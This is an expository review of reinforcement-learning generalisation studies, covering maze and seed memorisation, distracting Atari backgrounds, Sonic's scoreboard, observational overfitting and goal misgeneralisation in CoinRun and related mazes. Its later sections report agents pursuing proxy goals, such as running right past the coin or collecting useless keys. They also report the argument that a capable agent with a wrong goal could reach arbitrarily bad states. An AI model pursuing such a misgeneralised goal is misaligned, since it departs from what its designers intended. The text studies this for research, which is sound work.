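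Thrower is a simulated arm that throws a ball into a box. With one training seed, the box is always in the same place, so an agent can succeed by learning a single throw. Five seeds were enough for the policy to handle new positions. The researchers then built a harder version, ThrowerMulti, with five boxes and a number identifying the target. Agents still overfitted there with 100 seeds. With a single seed, test performance rose slightly at first and then fell as training continued.

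After training agents in the original Thrower task, the researchers also changed the test conditions. In one experiment they multiplied the starting state by up to 100, and in another they added random noise to the agent's observations. The table shows average test scores, and values closer to zero are better.

| Training seeds | Normal test | Starting state × 100 | Noise with variance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
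| 1 | −101.1 | −110.3 | −114.8 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −84.8 | −100.0 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −64.5 | −106.3 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −70.7 | −103.0 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −58.9 | −93.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement on the normal test came from the first five seeds. Agents trained on more seeds kept most of their advantage when the starting state changed, but lost much of it when the observations were noisy. Increasing the number of training seeds from 1 to 100 improved the normal score by about 51 points and the noisy score by about 21.

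Agents that controlled Acrobot from pictures were more fragile. With noise of variance 0.001, the agent trained on 100 seeds scored −84.7, about the same as without noise. At 0.002 it scored −200.3, and agents trained on fewer seeds also fell to around −200, so more varied training did not prevent the failure. Noise spread over the whole picture corrupts the information the agent needs, so this is not quite a case of distraction, and no misleading cue was involved.

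In the paper's own test with randomised rewards, the researchers divided the range of one variable, such as the angle of the pole, into three bins. With some probability, they multiplied each bin's reward by a random number between −1 and 1. The multipliers were fixed for each seed but differed between seeds. Agents trained on one seed learned the altered rewards. Agents trained on 100 seeds could not memorise all the alterations and learned the true reward instead, but their performance collapsed when every bin was altered.

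This seems to conflict with the maze study, where agents easily memorised 100 random mazes. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attribute the limit in Cartpole to the model's capacity. Another possible reason is that an agent can identify a maze from its layout at every step, while a cart and pole can pass through the same positions and speeds under many different seeds, so an agent without memory could not tell which multipliers apply. Cartpole is also a weak test because, as the authors note in a footnote, the normal reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up. A policy that learns to prolong the episode for an altered but positive reward will therefore do well on the original task too.

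Results with real images were less encouraging. In one task, the agent starts at the centre of a hidden picture of a handwritten digit, uncovers small parts of it by moving, and has to name the digit. A generalisation gap remained after training on 10,000 pictures, and it was larger than for an agent that received the whole picture, perhaps because one digit can produce many partly uncovered views. With a larger network, agents could also memorise random labels for all 10,000 pictures.

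These experiments mainly show memorisation, with some evidence of sensitivity to noise. The authors suggest that agents needed so few seeds in the standard simulators because these have "relatively little noise and spurious patterns". Later writers cite the paper as a warning about spurious patterns, but its main results come from tasks that, in the authors' view, contain few of them.

### Driving videos behind Atari games

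Zhang, Wu and Pineau wanted RL tasks with some of the visual complexity of the real world. They took 16 Atari games, mostly ones with black backgrounds, and replaced the black pixels with frames from driving videos, played in order. They trained four standard algorithms (PPO, ACKTR, A2C and DQN) with the original black background and with the videos. In four of the games, they also tried a background of random noise that changed every frame.

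Agents in those four games did best with a black background, worse with noise and worst with video, though the size of the effect varied. In Amidar, PPO and ACKTR scored almost as well with noise as with black, but much lower with video. In Beamrider, no algorithm learned a good policy with either noise or video. Across all 16 games, the videos made agents "completely fail in some games" and caused only a small drop in others. The paper presents scores as learning curves, without a table of final values, so it gives no exact figure for "completely fail".

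The researchers picked the videos at random from a set of 840, so a passing car, for example, gave the agent no information about where the monsters were or which button to press. They used the same 840 videos for training and testing, so there was no correlation of the kind Song and colleagues require, and none disappeared at test time.

The struggling agents had trained with videos behind the game from the start, so the experiment shows that distraction by irrelevant moving images can make a game much harder to learn. It does not show that an agent that has mastered the game with a black background fails when the scenery changes. Yet this is the study that Zhang, Lyle and colleagues cite as "2018a" for catastrophic failures.

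Some of the difficulty may also have come from poor visibility. The researchers shrank each frame to 84 by 84 pixels and converted it to grey, which could make small game objects hard to pick out against a street scene. Scores also differed greatly between two implementations of the same algorithms, and with the published code and default settings the researchers could reproduce earlier results for only some of the games.

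They repeated the experiment in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where the agent controls simple bodies such as a hopper, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". The agent received camera images in which videos replaced the floor. This time the videos made little difference, and the researchers suspected that the policies weren't using the images at all, rather than being robust to the change. To check, they replaced the entire observation with random noise. PPO and A2C still learned policies as good as those trained on real images.

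Such a policy is called open-loop, meaning it acts without using what it observes. The Brute is also open-loop when it replays a sequence, but it at least tracks its position in that sequence. The network here had no memory and received fresh noise at every step, so it had no way to track elapsed time and must have chosen its actions in the same way throughout the episode. If this did as well as using the camera, the agents with real images had probably learned rather poor policies too, and the researchers suspected that training had settled on a mediocre solution. They left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark and recommended the noise test for finding open-loop policies.

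The MuJoCo result shows a weakness in testing agents by changing only the background. An agent that ignores everything it sees will pass any such test, because the change cannot affect its actions. A stable score is good evidence that an agent is using the right features only if the agent also fails when those features are removed.

In the paper's other tasks, an agent moves around a photograph to classify it or to find an object. These tasks do use separate images for training and testing, and they measure how well standard algorithms perform on real pictures. The best algorithm found the right object in a street scene no more than about 40% of the time, but nothing in the design shows that a misleading cue caused the low score.

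### Does memorising a level count as using a spurious correlation?

The maze and seed studies could still support the claim if memorisation is itself a way of using spurious correlations, and there is a reasonable case that it is. In the four-door rooms, the chipped tile is correlated with success on the left during training but need not be elsewhere, so it fits the definition of a spurious feature. The only obvious difference from the lamp is that the tile appears in one room, while the lamp appears in all of them.

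The mazes with flipped rewards also fit the causal account of Deng and colleagues. The seed is a hidden common cause, like the builder's wiring plan. It determines both the layout of the maze and the value of its objects, and the agent uses one to predict the other. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau say they randomised rewards to examine whether agents "learn spurious patterns that will not generalize". *Bad Habits* mentions remembered action sequences, along with timers, as information that agents can use because it correlates with their progress through an episode.

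Other authors distinguish between the problems. *Invariant Policy Optimization* lists memorising the training environments and failing to ignore distractors as separate obstacles to generalisation. Song and colleagues designed their experiments to exclude several confounding factors, including overfitting to mazes.

Separating the two failures is useful because they respond differently to more training levels. An agent that remembers individual rooms gains from seeing more of them, since it eventually cannot remember them all and has to find a rule. An agent that follows the lamp has no reason to change if the extra rooms come from the same builder. In the mazes, increasing the number of training levels from 10 to 10,000 raised test reward from below zero to about 2. We should see this improvement if the agents had memorised levels, but also if they had relied on a cue that matched success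 by chance in a few levels. Later trials of remedies have measured how many levels agents need in other games.

The test mazes used by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues differ from the training mazes only in their random seeds, so they could not have revealed that an agent relied on a cue present in both sets. If the generator had always placed the diamonds next to a red square, an agent that looked for red squares would have earned a perfect score in both training and testing.

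If "spurious correlation" includes memorised levels, the maze study supports the claim, and a fall from 2.1 to −0.6 is severe enough to justify strong language. But the claim is then a warning about training on too few levels. These papers provide no evidence that an agent can train on thousands of levels and still depend on the wrong feature.

Some later authors describe the studies more precisely, and their descriptions would hold even without a misleading cue. Cobbe and colleagues cite the maze paper for agents' ability to memorise specific levels, and the paper on control tasks for the finding that generalisation improves with more training seeds. Kirk and colleagues cite "Zhang et al." among several sources for the observation that policies do badly in slightly altered environments and often fail on unseen seeds.

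None of the three studies tied a cue to success throughout training and then broke the link. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) still reported no known benchmark for spurious correlations in the state an agent acts on, and introduced eight driving and robot-manipulation tasks to provide one, although Song and colleagues had already built tasks with correlated backgrounds.

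## Song et al. 2020: the same task seen through different observations

Song and colleagues' work on correlated backgrounds starts from a commercial video game, *Sonic the Hedgehog*.

### The scoreboard in Sonic

In Sonic, the player runs and jumps from left to right through levels full of obstacles. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) turned three Sonic games into a benchmark with 47 training levels and 11 test levels. The agent earns reward for moving right. Reaching the end of a level is worth 9,000, plus up to 1,000 for finishing quickly. Most test levels reuse scenery and objects from the training levels but arrange them differently.

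Song and colleagues trained agents on the 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000. That is far from perfect play, but it is close to the average of 5,084 achieved by the best agent trained on all 47 levels in the original benchmark. That agent scored over 9,800 on some levels and below 2,000 on others.

The researchers then made saliency maps, which colour the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output. They blurred a small patch of the screen, measured how much the output changed, and repeated this across the image. The maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top-left corner, along with clouds and background textures. Song and colleagues suggest that all of these track progress through a level. As the agent advances, the timer counts up and the scenery slides backwards.

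In one follow-up experiment, the agent saw only the scoreboard, yet it still reached a training reward of 5,000. In the other, the researchers covered only the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. They tried this with two convolutional networks: NatureCNN, an early design for Atari games, and IMPALA, a deeper one. The table shows average reward on the test levels, with a standard deviation of 40 between training runs.

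| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard blacked out | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 89 (8%) |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 120 (11%) |

### What the Sonic result proves

The saliency maps are the weakest part of the evidence. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about RL agents that rested on such maps and found that only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. They then tested claims of their own, including one about the Atari game Amidar. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to decide where to go. They changed the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random values, without changing the game. The agent's reward changed in every case, and random values reduced it more than a frozen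 score did. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, so the maps could not show which changes would matter.

A bright patch on the Sonic timer therefore means that blurring the timer changes the agent's output, not that the agent reads the time and acts on it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and then testing them by experiment. Song and colleagues ran further experiments, so their claim is better supported than most in the survey.

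The scoreboard-only experiment shows that the scoreboard contains enough information to earn the training reward, but not that an agent with the whole screen relies on it. Similarly, an agent that saw only the lamp in the four-door rooms would earn a perfect training score, but we couldn't infer from that score whether an agent that saw both the lamp and the sign would rely on the lamp.

The time alone also seems unlikely to be enough. The timer starts from zero in every level, so an agent without memory that saw only the time would have to use the same schedule of button presses in all 47. The 2019 version of the paper describes this input as the scoreboard, while the conference version calls it the timer. In Sonic the scoreboard also shows the player's score and ring count, which could help an agent tell levels apart once it has picked something up. For comparison, Nichol and colleagues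 tested a program that, like the Brute, replays the best action sequences it has found in each level. It averaged 1,904 on the test levels while learning on them, although it had much less practice than Song's agents would have needed.

The best evidence that the scoreboard did some harm is that agents trained with it blacked out did somewhat better in the test levels. The increases are two to three times the spread between runs, so they are unlikely to be chance if each average covers several runs. The scoreboard's timer counts the same way in the test levels, but the right action at a given time is different. For example, jumping at 20 seconds may have cleared a gap in a training level, but there may be a wall at that point in a new level. Agents that trained without the scoreboard could not have learned such a rule. A more direct test would have been to change the timer shown to an agent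 that had already trained with it.

Removing the scoreboard helped only slightly. Both networks still scored almost 4,000 points below their training reward, and the improvement was only 2% to 3% of the original gap. This percentage is rough because the researchers averaged test reward over several starting positions in each level. An agent that starts near the end has less ground left to cover, so training and test rewards may not be on the same scale. Still, most of the gap must have come from something else. The agents may have used the scenery as they used the timer, memorised the layouts, or never learned to handle unfamiliar obstacles. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the layout changes along with everything else.

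The timer also differs from the red lamp, which marked the exit in every training room, because the right action at 20 seconds varies from one Sonic level to the next. The time is therefore useful only to an agent that has some idea which level it is in. This fits the caption in the conference version, which says the agent "could memorize optimal actions for training levels" from the timer. The Sonic agents failed badly on new levels, and a spurious feature probably contributed, but its measured effect was only about 100 points.

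### Control problems with 1,000 irrelevant numbers

Song and colleagues built tasks in which levels differ only in what the agent observes, as in their formal model, so that changes of layout would not affect the results. The simplest are linear-quadratic control problems, where the agent tries to hold a list of numbers, called the state, near zero without using large actions. By default, the agent receives 100 numbers that encode the state in the same way in every level, followed by 1,000 that encode it differently in each level. The researchers call the 1,000 numbers noise, but within any one level the agent can work out the state from them with perfect reliability. An agent that learns to do this will misread the state in a new level, where the encoding is different.

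The computer calculated the cost and its slope exactly, without trial and error, so unlucky exploration cannot explain the results. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant, changing inputs, which ranged from about 90 to 1,800. Quadrupling these inputs therefore roughly doubled the gap.

These problems test the claim about spurious correlations more directly than the 2018 studies did, because the experimenters created the correlation and then broke it while keeping the task the same. But, as in the one-step theorem, part of the gap may come from random initial weights rather than from anything the agent learned. Song and colleagues call the whole gap observational overfitting, which they define as overfitting to different observations of the same task. Only the part caused by learned reliance on the correlation matches the lamp-follower's failure,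 and we can't tell from the gap alone how large that part is.

The correlation also varied more than the lamp's. Each training level used a different code for the changing inputs but the same code for the invariant inputs, so training on several levels gave the agent evidence about which inputs to trust. A cue that works identically in every training level would give no such evidence.

Making a two-layer policy wider reduced the gap, just as adding linear layers did. In both cases the policy's combined weights ended up smaller, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that training larger policies favours simpler solutions. The starting weights may explain part of the effect. Each layer started as a random matrix scaled by one half, so a policy with more layers began with smaller combined weights, and in the one-step theorem smaller initial weights mean a smaller gap.

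### Simulated bodies

The next experiments used the same construction on standard control tasks from Gym, a collection of RL environments. The tasks included balancing a pole (CartPole) and moving simulated bodies such as a swimmer and a running "half-cheetah". The agent received 30 numbers that encoded the state the same way in every level and 100 that encoded it differently from level to level. It trained on ten levels by trial and error, using the PPO algorithm.

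Even with the same kind of observations, the results depended on the task. As training went on, the agent's reward on new levels improved noticeably in CartPole and Swimmer but not in some of the other tasks. The same amount of irrelevant input can therefore do more harm in one task than in another. A slightly wrong action has little effect in some tasks, but in others it may tip the body over beyond recovery. The paper shows these results as learning curves without a table, so it gives no single figure for how far performance fell.

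Larger networks often did better on new levels, but the benefit depended on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. Extra layers helped in CartPole with tanh, a smooth function, and extra width helped in Swimmer with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Tanh generally improved test reward. But the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers of a deep tanh network, and agents sometimes trained poorly, for instance in HalfCheetah. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, made deeper ReLU networks easier to train and improved their test reward.

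### Synthetic images and a memorisation test

Agents that play video games mostly use convolutional networks, so Song and colleagues turned the same control tasks into images. They fed the state, a short list of numbers, through a deconvolutional network that turned it into an 84-by-84-pixel image. Half of the image encoded the state the same way in every level, while the encoding in the other half changed between levels.

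Song et al. tested NatureCNN, IMPALA and IMPALA-LARGE, a version of IMPALA with more layers and residual connections. IMPALA-LARGE did best on new levels and NatureCNN worst, the same order as in CoinRun. Since the images in this experiment contain no characters, platforms or coins, the ranking cannot depend entirely on how well each network suits human-made pictures.

Song et al. then hid the consistent half of the image. An agent could do well in training only by learning each level's separate code, and nothing it learned could carry over to a new level. This is like removing the sign from the four-door rooms and leaving only the clues specific to each room.

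In Swimmer, the order reversed, with NatureCNN memorising best and IMPALA-LARGE worst. Yet Song and colleagues list IMPALA-LARGE as the largest of the three networks, with 823,000 weights to IMPALA's 622,000 and NatureCNN's 600,000. A linear-quadratic version of the test produced sharper limits.

| Network | Weights | Levels it could memorise | Levels it could not memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 | 50 |
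| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 | 5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | none tested | 2 |

Song et al. suggest that the networks that memorise poorly generalise well because memorising is hard for them. If a network has difficulty learning a separate code for each level, training may push it to rely on the part of the image that always means the same thing. Without that part, the network has nothing easier to learn and fails.

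The result could also be due to how hard the networks were to train. Song et al. kept the training settings fixed across networks, and the plotted runs last about 2.5 million steps. IMPALA-LARGE failed to learn two levels in that time, but it might still be able to represent a policy for both. A closely related network learned 100 CoinRun levels perfectly, so the limit is specific to this combination of images, task and training method. CoinRun levels share rules that make them easier to learn together, and Song et al. deliberately removed such rules from the memorisation test.

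### CoinRun with 100 training levels

Song and colleagues also trained 16 networks on 100 levels of CoinRun. Most were designed for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train and test image classifiers. An agent gets a reward of 10 each time it collects the coin, so an average of 5.5 means it succeeds in about 55% of attempts. The table shows some of the results, which Song and colleagues rounded to the nearest 0.5.

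| Network | Training reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| ShakeShake | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| ResNet, 101 layers | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| MobileNet-v1 and v2 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE with batch normalisation | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| AlexNet | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| VGG-16 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Relational Memory Core | 9.0 | 2.5 |

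Thirteen of the 16 networks reached the maximum training reward, but their test rewards ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. The other three reached 9.0 in training and 2.5 to 3.0 on the test. Training reward again did not show which networks would do well in new levels.

The drops are large, but they do not show that any agent followed a misleading cue. New CoinRun levels differ in platforms and obstacles as well as scenery, so an agent that had memorised 100 levels could produce the same scores.

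The Relational Memory Core, which uses attention to compare parts of its input, scored lowest. It received each pixel of a shrunken image as a separate input. Song et al. conclude that extracting useful features from the image matters more here than reasoning about how objects relate.

### Does a larger network generalise better?

Song and colleagues argue that implicit regularisation occurs in RL, and that extra layers or width can strengthen the preference for solutions that generalise. Implicit regularisation means that the training process favours some solutions over others even though the loss doesn't specify that preference. It is one explanation for why larger networks in supervised learning don't always overfit more, even though they have more room to memorise. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that standard networks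 can memorise training data with random labels and still generalise well when the labels are meaningful.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that in their mazes, larger convolutional networks memorised more than smaller ones but generalised about equally well. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from their own result, and suggest that larger networks may help mainly when agents overfit to the observations. This is plausible, since a maze image has no separate background for a network to learn to ignore.

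The two studies also changed different things when they made networks larger. IMPALA has only 4% more weights than NatureCNN, so size is very unlikely to explain their very different scores. The networks also differ in depth and in their use of residual connections. In the CoinRun table, ResNet earned the same test reward with 152 layers as with 50. IMPALA-LARGE, with under a million weights, matched the 152-layer ResNet, which has tens of millions. Architecture seems to matter more than the number of weights in these comparisons.

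The experiments that added width or depth to a plain network are better evidence for an effect of size. The effect was clear in the linear-quadratic problems, but in the Gym tasks it depended on the activation function. Song and colleagues also report that larger networks did better in CoinRun, where they gave fully connected networks a shrunken image as a flat list of 3,072 numbers. But these agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels, which leaves almost no generalisation gap to reduce, so the larger networks may simply have learned the game better.

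The two studies' results therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Larger networks can generalise better when part of the observation changes between levels, and they can also memorise more when memorising is the only way to earn reward. Neither study found that enlarging the network reliably makes an agent use the right feature.

### Why weight-based measures failed to predict the gap

If training reward cannot predict which agents will fail, another measurement taken during training might. Several candidates from supervised learning are based on the norms of a network's weights, which measure how large the weights are. When the weights are small, a slight change in the input cannot change the output much. Researchers have used this fact to prove upper limits on how badly a classifier can generalise.

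Song and colleagues tested these limits on their linear policies, where the calculations are simplest. A typical limit starts by multiplying together the largest amount by which each layer can stretch its input. This product overstates how much the whole policy stretches its input, because one layer may shrink the directions that another stretches. The product is then multiplied by a term that grows with the number of layers and weights. One version of that term divides each layer's sum of squared weights by the square of its maximum stretch, then adds the results across layers. A 100-by-100 layer contributes exactly 100 at its starting values in these experiments, so ten such layers would contribute 1,000.

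The calculated limits rose steeply as the researchers added layers, while the measured gap fell. An upper limit can be correct but too high to help predict the gap. When the researchers varied width, only the product of nuclear norms followed the gap, out of the products of norms they tried. The nuclear norm adds up how much a layer stretches its input in each direction.

They also tried margins, which measure how far a classifier scores its chosen answer above the next best one. In supervised learning, large margins on the training data often accompany good generalisation, once researchers adjust for the size of the weights. Song and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun by treating each observation as an image and the agent's action as its label.

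The adjustment made the margins worse at predicting generalisation. The norms in the denominator grew so much in larger networks that the adjusted margins shrank, even though Song and colleagues found that larger networks generalised better. They write on a poster about the work that "the norm of weights dominates everything". The norms alone predicted generalisation no better, because they generally kept growing after the agent's reward had levelled off.

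Margins are also less meaningful for an agent than for a classifier. A classifier's margin is measured against the correct label, but an agent's is measured against the action it took, which may be wrong. A large margin shows that the agent is confident, but it could be confident because it is following the timer. Some decisions also matter much more than others. A strong preference for jumping on empty ground may have no effect on the outcome, while a slight preference for the wrong action at the edge of a pit can end the episode.

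### Limits of the synthetic tasks

In the synthetic tasks, the changing part of the observation always occupies the same inputs. A policy can ignore it by setting one fixed group of weights to zero, and penalising large weights in the first layer reduced the gap substantially. Song and colleagues attach little importance to this result because their construction makes it too easy to achieve. The Sonic scoreboard also stays in one place, but clouds move across the screen and the character moves in front of them, so a network has to recognise such scenery before it can ignore it.

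The neural-network experiments used only PPO, an on-policy method, meaning the agent learns from its current behaviour. Song et al. leave open whether network size would have the same effects in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and often reuses old experience, or in evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights. The agents also had no memory, so they could not compare observations over time to work out which part had changed. Most RL networks at the time had fewer than a million weights, and the experiments stayed near that scale except for the large image classifiers in CoinRun.

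### A later test with fixed game rules

Other researchers adopted the term "observational overfitting". *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates Song's framework and describes the danger as a misleading signal that accompanies progress in training. The term's definition also covers agents that do badly because new observations are unfamiliar.

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, studied such failures in a platform game whose appearance they could change without affecting its rules, layout or rewards. They changed one aspect of the picture at a time and trained a convolutional network with PPO ten times for each of 34 pairs of conditions. Changing the background cut the average success rate from 0.90 to 0.42, but the result depended heavily on what the agent had seen in training.

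| Training background | Test background | Relative fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Random noise | 98.9% |
| Black | Purple | 92.2% |
| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 18.8% |
| One image | A different image | 9.6% |
| Three images | A different image | −1.3% |

These figures use the best score each agent reached at any point in training, so they present the agents' test performance favourably. Changing the background from black to purple caused near-total failure, but it did not break a useful correlation, because a plain black background gives the agent no information about where it is or when to jump. The network had not been trained on purple backgrounds, and under the distinctions drawn earlier its failure is distraction. After training on three colours or three images, most or all of the drop in performance disappeared.

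Cherepanov and colleagues also found that agents could keep moving through the level but fail to finish it. Changes to the whole picture, such as shifts in colour or brightness, reduced the average distance travelled by only 12% but cut the success rate from 83% to 11%. A policy that ignored the screen and always pressed right and jump earned far less reward, because each jump carried a penalty, but it succeeded 59% of the time, more often than the trained agents did with the altered picture.

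## Experiments that change one cue after training

The failure on a purple background in KAGE-Bench involved no misleading cue. To find out whether agents rely on such a cue, researchers need to keep it correlated with success throughout training, then test the agents without that correlation.

### The coin experiment

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place, next to a wall at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin at random reachable points. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, which scores 0 instead of 10.

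Memorisation is a poor explanation for this result. In Chiyuan Zhang's study, networks could no longer fully memorise 10,000 mazes with random rewards, and these agents trained on ten times as many levels. Unlike the 2018 papers, this experiment shows an agent that trained on a very large number of levels and still depended on the wrong feature. The extra levels did not help because the coin was in the same place in all of them.

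Some coins lie directly in the character's path, so even an agent that could not see coins would collect a few. Langosco and colleagues estimated how many. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts, even when the coin had never moved in training. The coin must have had some influence on them, so the paper's claim that the agent generally ignores the coin "completely" is slightly too strong.

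The researchers also trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which they placed the coin at random. They then counted how often each agent missed the coin and ran to the end in the test. The paper plots these rates without giving exact values. Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels (2,000 of 100,000) cut the rate to roughly a third, and moving it more often reduced it further. Learning from such rare levels could be very slow in the two-weight example, but here 200 million training steps were apparently enough for most of the improvement.

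This result shows that the same network and training method can produce an agent that goes for the coin. It does not prove that the fixed coin taught the other agents to follow a cue, because the 2% of levels also got this agent used to seeing a coin in the middle of a level. The other agents' behavior when the coin moved is better evidence. They still crossed the level safely and stopped at the far end, which an agent confused by a misplaced coin would have no particular reason to do.

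### Running right or running to the wall

An agent that goes to the end of the level might have learned to keep moving right or to head for the tall wall behind the coin. To distinguish these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The training method, PPO, produces both an "actor", which chooses the actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

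Removing the coin from the end of the level, where it had been throughout training, did not change the critic's estimate either. At least for the critic, this answers one possible objection to the coin experiment, that the agent had learned that coins are valuable but failed to recognise one in an unfamiliar place.

The agent's critic and actor also learned different substitutes for the coin: the critic valued the wall, and the actor moved right. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept going past that spot. Anyone who inspected only the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

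### Goal misgeneralisation and loss of capability

Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralisation. They contrast it with a capability failure, where the agent does nothing sensible in the new environment. Their slides illustrate this with a CoinRun screen whose contrast has changed so much that the agent's observations are corrupted. Either failure would leave the agent with little reward, but under goal misgeneralisation it would still play the game well.

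The formal definition compares two explanations of what the agent did. Let τ (tau) be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The first explanation is that the policy was trying to maximise some reward function R, and the second is that it was a "device" d, a fixed rule with no goal. Averaging over all the candidates of each kind gives two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

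Here η (eta) is the probability assigned to each candidate in advance. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the test is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over the trajectories it produces. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, so the agent need not contain a plan or a representation of a goal.

The researchers tested the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, where each square was a possible goal. A device could detect only the kind of square directly ahead. They generated four kinds of behaviour with written rules rather than a trained network. In the middle columns of the table, a lower number means the explanation fits better.

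| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets one memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly classed the misdirected policy as having a goal and the lost one as having none. But the researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to say in advance how likely each possible goal is. For CoinRun, they relied on watching the agent and on tests such as the permeable wall.

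Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a failure of capability, because a capable agent with the wrong goal could use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. The CoinRun agent gets no reward on a level where it misses the coin, but that is the worst outcome possible in the game, so the argument about arbitrarily bad states rests on reasoning about other systems.

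### Corners and keys

The same paper includes a maze where the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner in the test, wherever the cheese was. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location until the region was quite large.

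The cheese result looks less encouraging than the 2% result in CoinRun, though the two experiments varied the training in different ways. A randomly placed coin may be anywhere in a CoinRun level, so an agent that runs to the end will often get no reward. The agent has little reason to stop going to the corner first if the cheese is always near it. Training probably has to include cases where following the cue reduces the agent's reward.

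In another of their environments, Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. The test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

Here the substitute goal is a step towards the real one, and the link between them was never perfect. The agent also sometimes headed for the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show what it has already collected, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. That behaviour is hard to describe as capable pursuit of any goal, so the two kinds of failure are harder to separate in this game than in the definition.

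### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Whether the agent had learned the wrong goal depends on whether the designer wanted it to seek lines or yellow objects. Training didn't favor either goal, because the target was always a yellow line.

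Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels square to 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so in many trials the agent could see only one of the two objects.

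They rebuilt the game with a maze of 5 by 5 squares, objects that always stay visible, and pure colours. Training took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. For each main comparison, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 test levels.

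The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first and how long it took, to distinguish a preference from poor navigation. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, and one moving at random needs about 96. In a further check, agents heading for a line stepped on an invisible object along the way about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

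The original result held up when agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line. Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability to reach either object.

The explanation is that a computer stores each picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. A yellow line on a black background therefore appears identically in the red and green channels and not at all in the blue one. This closely resembles the two-weight example, where the agent saw the same number twice. An agent that happens to rely on the green channel will still see something like its training goal when the line turns green, but it will not see a red line.

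To test this, the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as they would if they used both channels. Agents' choices in this test also accounted for 56% of the variation in whether they preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

The channels explain only part of the agents' behaviour. Agents trained on a red line against black could detect the line in only one channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misdirected behaviour. But when these agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for the line and half for the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

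They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still moved capably. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour. All of the agents went through the same training procedure, and a researcher who trained only a few would probably have missed these behaviours.

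These results make it hard to say that agents "generalise by colour", because whether they did depended on the seed and on whether the test line was red or green. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds. The later study supports this for the red line, but the consistency did not extend to a small change in the test.

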